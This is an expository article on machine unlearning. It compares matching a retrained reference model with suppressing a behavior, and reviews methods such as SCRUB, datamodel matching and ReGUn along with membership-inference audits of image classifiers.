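# Matching a reference model or minimizing an unwanted behavior: two targets for changing an AI system

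## Two things an intervention can aim at

Developers often change an AI model after training to remove something it contains or does. For example, a customer may have asked them to delete her records, or testers may have found that a chatbot gives usable instructions for a weapon. Training a new model without the offending material would solve many of these cases, but doing so for every request costs too much when the model is large, so developers adjust the existing model instead. One large family of these adjustments is called machine unlearning. An unlearning method changes a trained model so that it is no longer influenced by given data or no longer shows a given behavior.

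Developers who change an AI system commonly aim at one of two targets. A matching target is to make the changed system indistinguishable from a reference, such as a model that was not trained on the data. A suppression target is to make the unwanted behavior as rare or as weak as possible. The two targets coincide if the reference never shows the behavior, but often it shows some, and then a developer has to choose between them.

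### A case in numbers

Suppose a language model was trained on a private person's records and, when asked where she works, names the right employer in 90% of trials. A model trained on the same data without her records would name it in 20% of trials, perhaps because other documents mention her town and profession, and one company employs most people in that profession there. The first model's rate should fall to 20% under a matching target and to 0% under a suppression target.

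In work on unlearning, the forget set holds the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, here her records, and the retain set holds the rest of the training data. The original model is the model before the intervention, which here answers correctly in 90% of trials. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to try to determine whether a given example was in its training data. An attacker who sees 90% correct answers about an obscure person would reasonably guess that her records were in the training data.

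The retrained model's 20% does not depend on her records. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) describes the same situation with a medical study. An attacker knows that Alice smokes, learns from the study that smoking and lung disease go together, and concludes that Alice is at high risk. The attacker would have reached this conclusion whether or not Alice took part. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that the standard definition of unlearning covers only the additional knowledge that training on the forget set produced. In the toy case, that is 90% minus 20%, or 70 percentage points.

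Such gaps occur in real models. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) report an image classifier that labeled 84% of its forget set correctly and still labeled 33% correctly after retraining without those images.

### Why anyone would stop at 20%

Alkhatib and colleagues think that nobody should aim to match a retrained model. They would prefer a model that trained on a person's data but is certified not to reveal private facts about her over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal them. They give the example of an image generator that was trained only on openly licensed pictures but can still draw SpongeBob SquarePants. Deleting data and retraining cannot help the character's owner, because there is nothing to delete. They instead propose two bounds on outputs. The model must give acceptable answers on at least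 a share 1 − α of the retained material, and it must fail to give them on at least a share β of the material to forget. With β at 0.99, the toy model may name the employer in at most 1% of trials, regardless of what a retrained model would have done.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, take the opposite view, that lower is not always better, and want to keep the word "unlearning" for the matching target. They observe that a model that refuses every question about the forget set gets a perfect score on any test that rewards fewer correct answers, but behaves unlike a retrained model, which would still give some partly correct answers. Refusal can also hide the remaining influence of the data. If a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to remove them, the model can refuse those particular problems but keep the skill it gained from the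 traces.

Another argument against aiming for zero is that it can harm privacy. If someone asks the toy model the question twenty times and never gets the right employer, that suggests somebody had the fact removed, because a retrained model would miss twenty times in a row with a probability of only 0.8²⁰, about 1.2%. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, found this effect in image classifiers. Several unlearning methods aim for the lowest possible score on a membership inference attack, and they often pushed it below the score of a model that had never seen the images. A distinguisher that relied partly on this difference could tell the unlearned model from the retrained one in more than 60% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. Alkhatib and colleagues concede a version of this point, noting that a model that gives one fixed output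 for everything it should forget makes those inputs easy to identify.

Much of this disagreement is about what the person asked for. If she wants her records to make no difference, 20% is the right rate and 0% is too low. But a model with that 20% rate fails one time in five if she wants nobody to learn her employer from it. Data-protection law is closer to the first reading, and Alkhatib and colleagues accept that a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy rules about the use of personal data.

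### Two ways to measure the distance

A matching target needs a measure of how far the changed model still is from the reference. The most common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is zero only when P and Q are equal, and swapping them generally changes the result. The toy case has two outcomes, "right employer" and "anything else". The retrained model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the original model 0.9 and 0.1:

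KL(retrained‖original) = 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) = −0.301 + 1.664 = 1.363

KL(original‖retrained) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146

Those two values are fairly close. For the fully suppressed model, with probabilities 0 and 1, the two directions give very different results. KL(suppressed‖retrained) is ln(1/0.8), or 0.223, but KL(retrained‖suppressed) is infinite because it contains the term 0.2 · ln(0.2/0). The two directions therefore rank the original and suppressed models in opposite orders. With the retrained model second, suppression looks like a large improvement on the original model, but with the retrained model first, it looks infinitely worse than doing nothing. Putting the reference first heavily penalizes a model for never doing what the reference sometimes does. Putting it second mainly penalizes a model for often doing what the reference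 rarely does, and penalizes omissions only slightly.

The other measure comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a group without exposing any one member. Two random quantities X and Y are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ and Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ.

In differential privacy, X and Y are the results of one procedure on two datasets that differ in a single person's record. In unlearning, X is the unlearned model and Y is the retrained one. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows for cases where that limit fails. When ε and δ are both 0, the two distributions are identical, which researchers call exact unlearning. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a competition between unlearning methods, fixes δ at a small value and compares the methods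 by their ε.

Let S be the single result "right employer". The retrained model produces it with probability 0.20 and the fully suppressed model with probability 0, so the definition requires

0.20 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

Changing ε doesn't help, because it only changes a factor that multiplies zero. The suppressed model satisfies the definition if and only if δ is at least 0.20, which is far above the useful range. *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) allowed a nonzero δ to relax the ratio for events that are not especially likely, which does not cover something that happens in one answer in five. Privacy researchers usually want δ well below one divided by the number of records, since a larger δ would permit a procedure that publishes a few people's records in full. For a million records, that means well below 0.000001.

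The table compares four versions of the model with the retrained one.

| Right employer named in | KL(retrained‖model) | KL(model‖retrained) | Smallest ε when δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of trials (original model) | 1.36 | 1.15 | 2.08 |
| 20% (exact match) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% (nearly suppressed) | 0.43 | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| 0% (fully suppressed) | infinite | 0.22 | none |

The 1% row is surprising. Both KL values put the nearly suppressed model much closer to the retrained model than the original is, but ε puts it farther away, because 20% is twenty times 1%, while the original and retrained models differ by at most a factor of eight on any outcome. "Close to the reference" therefore means little without a stated measure.

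### What a reference is for

In unlearning, the goal is to match the retrained reference model, so any remaining difference from it is an error, whether the result is above or below 20%.

A reference model can also limit how much a model changes in pursuit of another goal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgments, and developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the model before this training. They don't aim for a divergence of zero, which would mean that the training had changed nothing. A KL divergence of 1.15 is therefore a clear failure for an unlearning method but may be acceptable in RLHF if the answers improve.

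Research on side effects uses a reference to measure changes in the world. For example, designers may want an agent to carry a box across a room and disturb little else. They measure the disturbance by comparing the room afterwards with the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. They don't want the agent to match this baseline completely either, because then the box would not have moved.

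Some references already exist, while others are counterfactual and harder to obtain. The starting model in RLHF is a saved file, so engineers can run it on any prompt. A retrained model exists only if someone pays for the retraining. Brimhall and colleagues could retrain many times because they worked with a small classifier and a standard set of 50,000 training images. For a large language model, Yoon and colleagues suggest stand-ins, such as the last checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training or a smaller-scale retraining study, and they ask researchers to state what the stand-in does and does not approximate. The inaction baseline is even harder to obtain, because outside a simulator nobody can return to the moment before the agent acted and observe what would have happened if it had not.

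A counterfactual reference covers many possible models because, as Triantafillou and colleagues note, retraining with different random seeds yields slightly different weights each time. The 20% in the toy case is therefore an average over possible retrained models. The toy case supplied that number, but a developer with a real deletion request would have to estimate it, and a bad estimate makes the matching target wrong. A suppression target can be set to 0% in advance without any estimate, which probably explains a good part of its popularity.

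### What gets compared

The calculations above compare outputs, the probabilities of different answers to a question. Most formal definitions of unlearning instead compare weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. They require the unlearned weights and the retrained weights to follow nearly the same probability distribution. This guarantee carries over to outputs, because no computation on two (ε, δ)-indistinguishable quantities can make them easier to tell apart. The suppressed model fails the test on its answers, so it must also fail on its weights.

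Geometric closeness between two sets of weights is a much weaker property. Alkhatib and colleagues flipped the signs of randomly chosen first-layer weights in five image classifiers, a change of at most 2% in the overall weights. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points in the most robust classifier and by 82 in the least robust. This is evidence against methods that only bring the weights near those of one retrained model. Alkhatib and colleagues present it as evidence against matching a retrained model at all, but it doesn't undermine the probabilistic definition when ε and δ are small.

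Two models can produce the same outputs and still differ in their weights. For example, both can name the employer in 20% of trials while one still stores the fact in a form that a little more training would bring back. Brimhall and colleagues therefore define their test twice, once for an adversary who can only query the model and once for one who has its weights.

Measuring side effects means comparing states of the world, including where objects are, what has broken, and which options remain open. Two agents with different weights and movements count as equal if they leave the world in the same state.

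## Deleting a person's images from a classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. Many classifiers are small enough to retrain without the deleted images, so researchers can check how close the model produced by a deletion method comes to the retrained one. Suppose a woman asks a company to delete her photographs from the training data of a face classifier. The company then has to decide how often the changed model should get those photographs wrong.

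In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argued that how much error a model should have on the forget set depends on why the data must be deleted. They say they were the first to argue this. If the data carries a harmful bias or outdated information, they want the highest possible error, because the model should never give those labels again. If a user has asked for deletion for privacy, they want the error to be only as high as that of a model retrained without the data. They also studied data with wrong labels, where success means that the model stops confusing the affected classes.

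Researchers still switch between the two targets. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) treat the retrained model as the gold standard when they delete images from classifiers, but they aim to suppress nudity when they apply their method to an image generator.

### How SCRUB works

The method that Kurmanji and colleagues proposed, SCRUB, starts with two copies of the original model. The teacher stays frozen, while the student starts from the same weights and changes during training. For an image x, the distance between them is

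d(x) = KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities).

Training minimizes a loss with three terms:

(α/N_r) Σ d(x_r) + (γ/N_r) Σ ℓ(x_r, y_r) − (1/N_f) Σ d(x_f)

The first two sums run over the N_r retain-set images and the third over the N_f forget-set images. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on retained images. The second term uses the cross-entropy ℓ, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is low when the student gives the correct label y a high probability. The third term has a minus sign, so training pushes the student away from the teacher on the forget set. The constants α and γ set the weights of the first two terms.

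This loss does not include the retrained model, and its third term has no natural stopping point because the KL divergence, with the teacher first, has no upper limit, as with the fully suppressed toy model. If the teacher gives the label a probability of 99% and all other labels together 1%, the distance is about 4.5 for a student that gives the label 1% and about 9.1 for one that gives it 0.01%.

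Training on all three terms at once made the loss oscillate, since the student had to move away from the teacher on some images and stay close on others. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of steps. In a maximizing step, the student passes once through the forget set and moves away from the teacher. In a minimizing step, it passes once through the retain set and trains on the first two terms. They often finish with a few extra minimizing steps to restore accuracy on the retained images. Using only maximizing steps also raised the error on retained images, while using too few let the error on the forget set fall back. Deleting 100 images from a ResNet-18, a common classifier design, took five steps of each kind and about a seventh of the time needed for retraining.

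### Going back to an earlier version

SCRUB is designed to produce a high error on the forget set, which suits removing a bias. For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues add a procedure called rewinding. They save the student after every epoch and, when training ends, go back to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to a reference value.

The best reference value would be the retrained model's error on the forget set, but measuring it would require the retraining the developer wants to avoid. The estimate used instead is the final student's error on held-out images of the same class as the forget set, which no version of the model trained on. A retrained model has never seen the deleted images, so it should do about as well on them as on other unseen images of that class. The final student has roughly lost what it learned from the forget set, so its correct answers on the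 held-out images come from the retained data.

The held-out images have to come from the same class as the deleted images because some classes are harder to classify than others. If a classifier misclassifies a third of unseen dog images but few unseen ship images, a held-out set drawn from all classes would give too low an error rate as the stopping point for deleted dog images.

Rewinding can only lower the error on the forget set, so it is unlikely to help if the final student still does too well on those images. This happened to Kurmanji and colleagues in some cases because they had tuned the training to preserve performance on the other images.

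### When forgetting exposes the data

The clearest test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Kurmanji and colleagues deleted 100 training images of dogs from a ResNet-18 and kept the other dog images. They trained a simple attacker to use the model's loss on each image to distinguish the deleted images from unseen images of dogs. An attacker that learns nothing from the loss is right 50% of the time. The table gives averages over three runs.

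| Model | Error on the deleted images | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 65.33% |
| SCRUB | 71.67% | 78.00% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 19.33% | 58.67% |
| Retrained | 29.33% | 54.00% |

Maximal forgetting exposed the deleted images more than doing nothing did. The original model made them identifiable because it did too well on them, and the SCRUB model because it did too badly. As a rough calculation using errors alone, if the model gets about 29% of unseen dogs wrong, as the retrained model did with the deleted ones, an attacker who guesses "deleted" whenever the model is wrong will be right for 72% of the deleted images and 71% of the unseen ones. The actual attacker had the exact losses and did better. Researchers sometimes call it the Streisand effect when trying to forget data exposes it, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house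 made the photograph famous.

Rewinding removed most of the exposure but did not reproduce the retrained model. The average error of 19.33% was ten points too low, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points over the three runs. One reason may be that SCRUB runs for only a few epochs, so there are few saved versions to choose from.

### When a high error does no harm

Rewinding made no difference when Kurmanji and colleagues deleted a whole class. A model retrained without any dog images never predicts "dog", so its error on the deleted images is 100%. SCRUB's error was also 100%. The attack was right 52.20% of the time against SCRUB and 49.33% against the retrained model.

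One experiment used a set of celebrity faces in which each class is one person. When 100 photographs of one celebrity were deleted and the rest kept, a ResNet retrained without them still recognized the person in all but 1.67% of the deleted photographs. SCRUB's error on those photographs was 6.00%, and the attack did about as well as guessing. Someone who has only some of her photographs deleted can therefore expect a correctly unlearned model to recognize her in nearly all of the deleted ones. If she wants the classifier to stop recognizing her, matching a retrained model achieves that only if all her photographs are deleted.

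When the images to be forgotten had wrong labels, maximal forgetting did about as well as retraining. Kurmanji and colleagues took a small dataset with 100 training images per class and swapped the labels of 50 images in each of two classes. The original ResNet then confused the two classes on an average of 92 of 200 test images. Retraining reduced this to 18.3, SCRUB to 19.7 and the next best method to 27. In a larger test with 4,000 wrong labels, SCRUB again about matched retraining on a ResNet (30.3 confusions with SCRUB, 31.3 with retraining) but did worse on another design (54.0 with SCRUB, 23.7 with retraining).

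The two targets are nearly the same here because a model trained only on correct labels rarely predicts the wrong ones anyway. In the small test, the retrained ResNet's predictions differed from 90% of the deleted labels, and SCRUB's differed from 96%. With the 100 dogs, the deleted labels were correct, and the retrained model still predicted most of them.

### A separate test for each image

The attacker in these tests applied one rule to all images, whereas LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack published in 2022, uses a different rule for each image. The attacker trains many "shadow models" of her own on random halves of the data, so about half of them have seen any given image. For each image, she records the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve. She then fits one curve to the values from models that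 saw the image and another to the values from those that did not, and checks which curve makes the attacked model's value more likely.

Kurmanji and colleagues adapted LiRA to unlearning by replacing the first group with models that trained on the image and then unlearned it. The attacker therefore also has to run the unlearning method on her shadow models. If the two curves have heights F and U at the observed value, she estimates the probability that the image was deleted as F/(F + U). Perfect unlearning would make the curves coincide, so her estimate would be 1/2 for every image.

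A hypothetical example shows why this attack is stronger. Models trained without an easy photograph assign its label a probability of 95%, and models trained without a hard one assign its label 30%. After unlearning, the model assigns 60% to both. An attacker who uses one threshold for all images can't detect anything unusual, but an attacker who uses separate curves for each image can tell that 60% is too low for the easy photograph and too high for the hard one.

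SCRUB with rewinding resisted the adapted attack better than the other methods Kurmanji and colleagues tried. Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou, who had both worked on SCRUB, then examined it more closely with others in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024). The team trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per classifier, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. They compared an attack that uses one rule for all images with U-LiRA, their version of LiRA. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. Against SCRUB, the single-rule attack fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The methods ranked similarly under both attacks, so a weak attack may still show which method is better, even though it understates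 the risk.

The averages also hid differences between images. Every method left some deleted images more exposed than before. SCRUB stops when its average error on the forget set is about right, even if the errors on individual images are much too high or too low.

Hayes and colleagues also saw the effect of excessive forgetting in a language model. They trained the model on 100 random strings of characters and then ran an unlearning method. The method had unlearned the strings by the second pass, but from the third pass on the strings became more exposed again, and by the tenth the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning. Examples reach their best point at different times, so no single stopping point suits all of them.

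These attacks assume that the attacker knows the training and unlearning methods and has access to similar data. The classifiers in the study reached only 73% accuracy, partly because Hayes and colleagues left out data augmentation, a standard technique that reduces memorization. The exact rates may therefore not hold for better-trained models.

### What audits have found since

Many papers on new methods still report averages. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares methods by their average gap to the retrained model over four measures: accuracy on deleted, retained and test images, and the success of a membership inference attack. When a random tenth of CIFAR-10 is deleted, the best variant of its method has a gap of 2.23, against 16.90 for gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the deleted images. The average gap penalizes excessive forgetting, but it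 cannot show whether particular images remain exposed.

*Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses U-LiRA and calls it the strongest attack on individual examples in unlearning so far. But the choice of images may matter more than the choice of attack. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) used ordinary LiRA to find the images that a classifier had memorized most strongly. They measured attacks by the AUC, the probability that the attacker ranks a deleted image above one the model never saw. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Against SCRUB, their attack had an AUC of 52% on randomly chosen images. The AUC on memorized images was 57% when they deleted only those images, and 73.53% when they also deleted images that the model had hardly memorized. They suspect that SCRUB averages its updates over a batch,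 so that memorized images in a mixed batch get too little correction.

Their comparison with U-LiRA supports the same conclusion. Against SCRUB, U-LiRA was right 53.75% of the time on random images of one class and 62.8% of the time on the memorized images. Their own attack reached 65.5% on the memorized images, so most of the gain came from the choice of images. They also found that SCRUB and a version of gradient ascent differed from retraining by almost the same amount in accuracy on the deleted images, 7.5 and 7.75 points. But an attacker allowed to mistake only 1% of unseen images for deleted ones identifies 8.5% of the memorized deleted images under SCRUB and 22.75% under gradient ascent.

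Naderloui and colleagues also separate privacy from closeness to retraining. For privacy, they compare deleted images with images that the same kind of unlearned model never saw, because an outsider has only the final model. For closeness to retraining, they compare the unlearned model's outputs on deleted images with a retrained model's. One method, which removes small weights from the network and then trains it further, did well on privacy. The attack distinguished deleted images from unseen ones correctly 54.4% of the time, but a test could tell the method's outputs from a retrained model's 81.1% of the time. This is probably because removing weights changes the model's behavior on deleted and unseen images alike, which makes it differ from the retrained model without making the deleted images stand out. Protecting privacy from an outsider therefore requires less than fully matching the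 retrained model.

A failed attack is also weak evidence that the data's influence is gone. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *SMI* that deleted images and images the model never saw occupy different positions in its internal feature space. Audits that count every undetected image as forgotten therefore overestimate forgetting.

Deleting one person's images can harm the privacy of others whose images remain in the training data. Hayes and colleagues found that one method left nearly 70% of the retained images they tested more exposed than before, perhaps because many methods train further on the retained data. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) confirms that retained data can become more exposed, based on tests of five methods on six datasets with an attacker who sees the model both before and after the deletion. Perfectly matching a model retrained without the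 deleted images protects the person who asked for deletion, but it may still leave others more exposed. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and retrained from scratch. Records that had been safe then became exposed, probably because they were now the most unusual ones left.

*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearned models on slightly altered copies of deleted images. It divides the unlearned model's probability of labeling a copy correctly by the retrained model's probability. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model still recognizes something that the retrained model does not. On CIFAR-10, this happened for more than 7% of deleted images after changes too small to notice. Gradient ascent erred in the opposite direction, mislabeling 61% of the deleted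 images, compared with 9.47% for the retrained model.

The ideal ratio is 1, but a developer can't compute the ratio without a retrained model. Hsu and colleagues instead search for altered copies of the deleted images that the model still labels correctly and raise its loss on them, which can only lower the ratio. They consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable than one above 1. That is reasonable if the worry is that a face-recognition payment system will still accept someone who has opted out, but the SCRUB results show that an unusually high error can also reveal who asked for deletion. Hsu and colleagues' method had an error of 14.63% on the deleted images, about five points higher than the retrained model's.

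## Estimating a retrained model that does not exist

Kurmanji and colleagues could judge SCRUB because they had also retrained the classifier without the deleted images. A company that wants to match a retrained model without paying for the retraining must first estimate how that model would behave.

### Every image has its own target

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the missing targets problem. Many unlearning methods combine gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. But the loss on a deleted image should rise only as far as the retrained model's loss on that image, which differs from image to image. The loss should hardly rise on some deleted images, because the model can recognize them from similar images that remain, and it should rise on some retained images, because the images most like them were deleted.

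In a plain-language account of the same work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues write that a language model trained without Harry Potter might still be able to recite "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more", because other novels and legal cases contain similar sentences.

Hayes and colleagues had found that no single stopping point suits every example. To show this for SCRUB, Georgiev and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the retrained models' outputs on each image and checked how closely SCRUB's average output matched the curve as training went on. For many deleted images, SCRUB's output came close to the retrained models' outputs and then moved past them.

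### Copying the answers of a retrained model

Suppose the company could not see the retrained model's weights but could ask for its outputs on some images. Georgiev and colleagues call such a model an oracle, and their oracle matching algorithm trains the original model to copy it. The training images are the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. Training reduces

Σ ‖f_x(θ) − f_x(retrained)‖²,

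where f_x(θ) is the list of scores, one per label, that a model with weights θ gives to image x. Each image now has its own target. Once the model reaches it, that image's term is zero and no longer changes the weights, so there is much less danger of going too far.

On small image classifiers, oracle matching came close to the retrained models with less than 5% of the computation needed for full retraining. Retraining from scratch needed more than 60% of the full computation to do as well on the deleted images. A sample of retained images equal to about 4% of the training data was enough for the model to match the oracle on most of the other retained images too.

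A regression experiment shows why this training must include the deleted examples. Georgiev and colleagues fitted a linear model with 400 weights to 100 random points, then deleted five of the points. Less than 0.01% of the change from the original to the retrained weights lay in directions spanned by the retained points, so copying the oracle on those points alone made almost no progress. Combining ordinary training with gradient ascent on the deleted points worked well at first but then diverged, while oracle matching on all 100 points converged. Georgiev and colleagues also prove that, with random batches, the squared error of oracle matching shrinks by a constant factor per step. Ordinary training on the retained points has an error of at least order 1/t² after t steps.

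### Predicting those answers

The company does not have the oracle's answers, but it can predict them with a datamodel. This is a formula that takes a list of training images and predicts what a model trained on them would output for one particular image x. Georgiev and colleagues use a linear formula. They train m models on random halves S₁, …, S_m of the training set, record each model's output f_x(S_j) on x, and solve the regression

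β = argmin_w (1/m) Σ_j (w · 1_j − f_x(S_j))² + λ Σ_i |w_i|.

Here 1_j is a list with a 1 for every training image in S_j and a 0 for every other one, so w · 1_j adds up the coefficients of the images that model j trained on. The first part of the expression makes the predictions accurate, and the second keeps most coefficients at zero. The resulting β_i estimates how much training on image i adds to the output on x. To predict the output after a deletion, one subtracts the coefficients of the deleted images from the original model's output:

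h(x) = f_x(original) − Σ β_i, with the sum over the forget set.

Suppose the original model gives a photograph of a dog a score of 5.0 for "dog". The photograph's own coefficient is 1.2, and two photographs of similar dogs in the forget set have coefficients of 0.8 and 0.5. Subtracting all three coefficients gives a target of 2.5, while subtracting only the photograph's own gives 3.8. In the experiments, this shortcut worked for randomly chosen forget sets but did worse when the deleted images resembled one another, as one person's photographs would.

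Datamodel matching is oracle matching with h(x) in place of the oracle's answers. A company could skip the training and output h(x) directly, but it would then need a new datamodel for every new image. It would also have to keep the original model, which privacy rules may not allow. The same worry presumably applies to the thousands of other models used to estimate the coefficients, since about half of them were trained on any given deleted image.

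Training those models also takes most of the computation, but the comparison with retraining leaves this out because the company does it only once. The main experiments used 20,000 models trained on half the data, which took roughly as much computation as 10,000 full trainings. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 models are enough for effective unlearning, which is still about 500 full trainings. If each deletion then takes 5% of the computation of a retraining, the total falls below that of retraining every time after about 530 deletions. TRAK, a faster way to estimate the coefficients, needs about a thousandth of the computation of the full regression. It gave a worse match but still outperformed the earlier unlearning methods.

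The number of labels also limits this method, because each label's score needs its own regression. That is manageable for ten classes but not for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces, so researchers who match a language model to an oracle have to obtain the oracle in other ways.

### Measuring the match

To compare methods, Georgiev and colleagues introduced the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. The margin is a number that measures how strongly a classifier favors the correct label over the others. They train 100 models without the forget set, and another 100 on all the data, which then unlearn the forget set. For each image x they sort the margins from each group into 20 bins and compute

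KLoM(x) = KL(margins of the retrained models ‖ margins of the unlearned models).

A score of zero means the two groups behave alike on that image. An empty bin could make the score infinite, as the zero probability did in the toy case. Georgiev and colleagues therefore give empty bins a probability of 0.00001, which caps the score at about 12.

KLoM detects a failure that membership tests miss. Suppose an unlearning method ruins the classifier, leaving it with a margin of 7 on every image. An attacker using U-LiRA has learned to expect a margin of 7 from unlearned models, so she always answers "deleted". She is right about all the deleted images and wrong about all the unseen ones. Her accuracy is 50%, the same as it would be against a perfect unlearning method. A classifier that guesses at random also passes U-LiRA, because it treats deleted and unseen images alike. Both classifiers fail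 KLoM because retrained models behave differently. In practice, gradient ascent with too large a step size brought U-LiRA's accuracy close to 50% while the classifier's accuracy on unseen images fell by 20%.

However, KLoM has to be measured on more than the deleted images. The table shows each method's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the settings that gave it the best KLoM on those images.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Retrained | Datamodel matching |
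|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random images | 88.48% | 88.36% | 88.51% | 89.70% |
| 100 similar images | 88.07% | 81.99% | 88.51% | 89.86% |
| 500 images from two opposite groups | 10.92% | 85.36% | 88.46% | 89.89% |

In the last row, the gradient-ascent setting that looked best on the deleted images produced a classifier about as accurate as random guessing among ten labels. Georgiev and colleagues therefore also compute KLoM on retained and unseen images, where many earlier methods did worse overall than leaving the model alone. Datamodel matching came close to full retraining, though its outputs on some retained images still differed noticeably. The researchers suspect that the extra training undoes some of the original overfitting to those images. There was also a small mismatch in accuracy, with the unlearned models scoring more than a percentage point above the retrained ones.

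### Held-out images as a cheaper stand-in

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) presents a method, Reference-Guided Unlearning (ReGUn), that does not need the thousands of extra models. SCRUB's rewinding uses held-out images of the same classes only to decide when to stop, whereas ReGUn gets its training target from such images.

For each batch B_f of deleted images, the method draws a batch B_h of held-out images with the same number from each class. It runs the original model on B_h and averages the predicted probabilities into a single distribution q. Training then reduces

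(λ_f/|B_f|) Σ KL(q ‖ p_θ(x)) + (λ_r/|B_r|) Σ ℓ(x, y),

where the first sum runs over the deleted images and the second over a batch B_r of retained ones. p_θ(x) is the current model's prediction for image x, ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and λ_f and λ_r weight the two parts.

The table gives the average distance to the retrained model, in percentage points, across four measures: accuracy on retained, deleted and test images, and the AUC of a membership attack. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. "Best other" is the best of nine competing methods in each row. The nine did not include datamodel matching.

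| Data and share deleted | Original model | ReGUn | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 3.88 | 1.21 | 1.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 3.88 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 4.79 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1% | 19.21 | 5.82 | 3.73 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10% | 19.58 | 3.05 | 5.93 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 50% | 23.58 | 1.37 | 3.32 |

These average results are good for a method that needs little more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, but some individual results were far from the retrained model's. With 10% of Tiny-ImageNet deleted, ReGUn's test accuracy was 52.7%, against 59.3% for the retrained model. With 1% deleted, it labeled 52.9% of the deleted images correctly, against 61.5% for the retrained model. The attack's AUC was 45%, so it tended to rate the deleted images as less likely to be training data than unseen ones.

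In the formula, all the deleted images in a batch share the target q, which may be one reason for such misses. If the batch holds equal numbers from ten classes, an accurate model's average prediction gives each label about 10%, whereas a retrained CIFAR-10 model still labels 94% of the deleted images correctly. Minimizing the first term alone would therefore make the model's predictions for these images far too uncertain. The retained images counteract this, so the result depends on the balance between λ_f and λ_r. ReGUn replaces the missing targets with one rough target per batch, while datamodel matching estimates one for each image.

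The reference q comes from the original model, which did train on the deleted images. When Mirlach and colleagues computed q from a retrained model instead, the results were about equally good. The two models disagreed on individual held-out images, but averaging removed at least 88% of the disagreement, and what remained was smaller than the effect of drawing a different held-out batch. The original model can't stand in for a retrained one when a company deletes a whole class, because it still recognizes that class in held-out images and a retrained model would not.

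### The same weights from different data

Some researchers object to using a retrained model as the reference. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it has unlearned something, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

Thudi and colleagues start from the fact that each training step moves a neural network's weights by an average over a batch of examples, and averages over large batches tend to be alike. Let σ² be the total variance of the update from a single example and b the batch size. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a batch's update lies ε or more from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1, b = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 10%. At least 90% of batches are then within 0.1 of the mean, and any two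 of those are within 0.2 of each other. For each training step that used a deleted image, a dishonest company can therefore look for a batch without the image that gives nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. It gives the company a plausible training log that omits the image, although the model hasn't changed.

They tried this on single training steps of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew many batches without the deleted image and kept the one whose update came closest to the true next weights. With large batches, the remaining error was about 10⁻⁶, and it stayed below 10⁻⁴ when they drew from only a sixtieth of the data.

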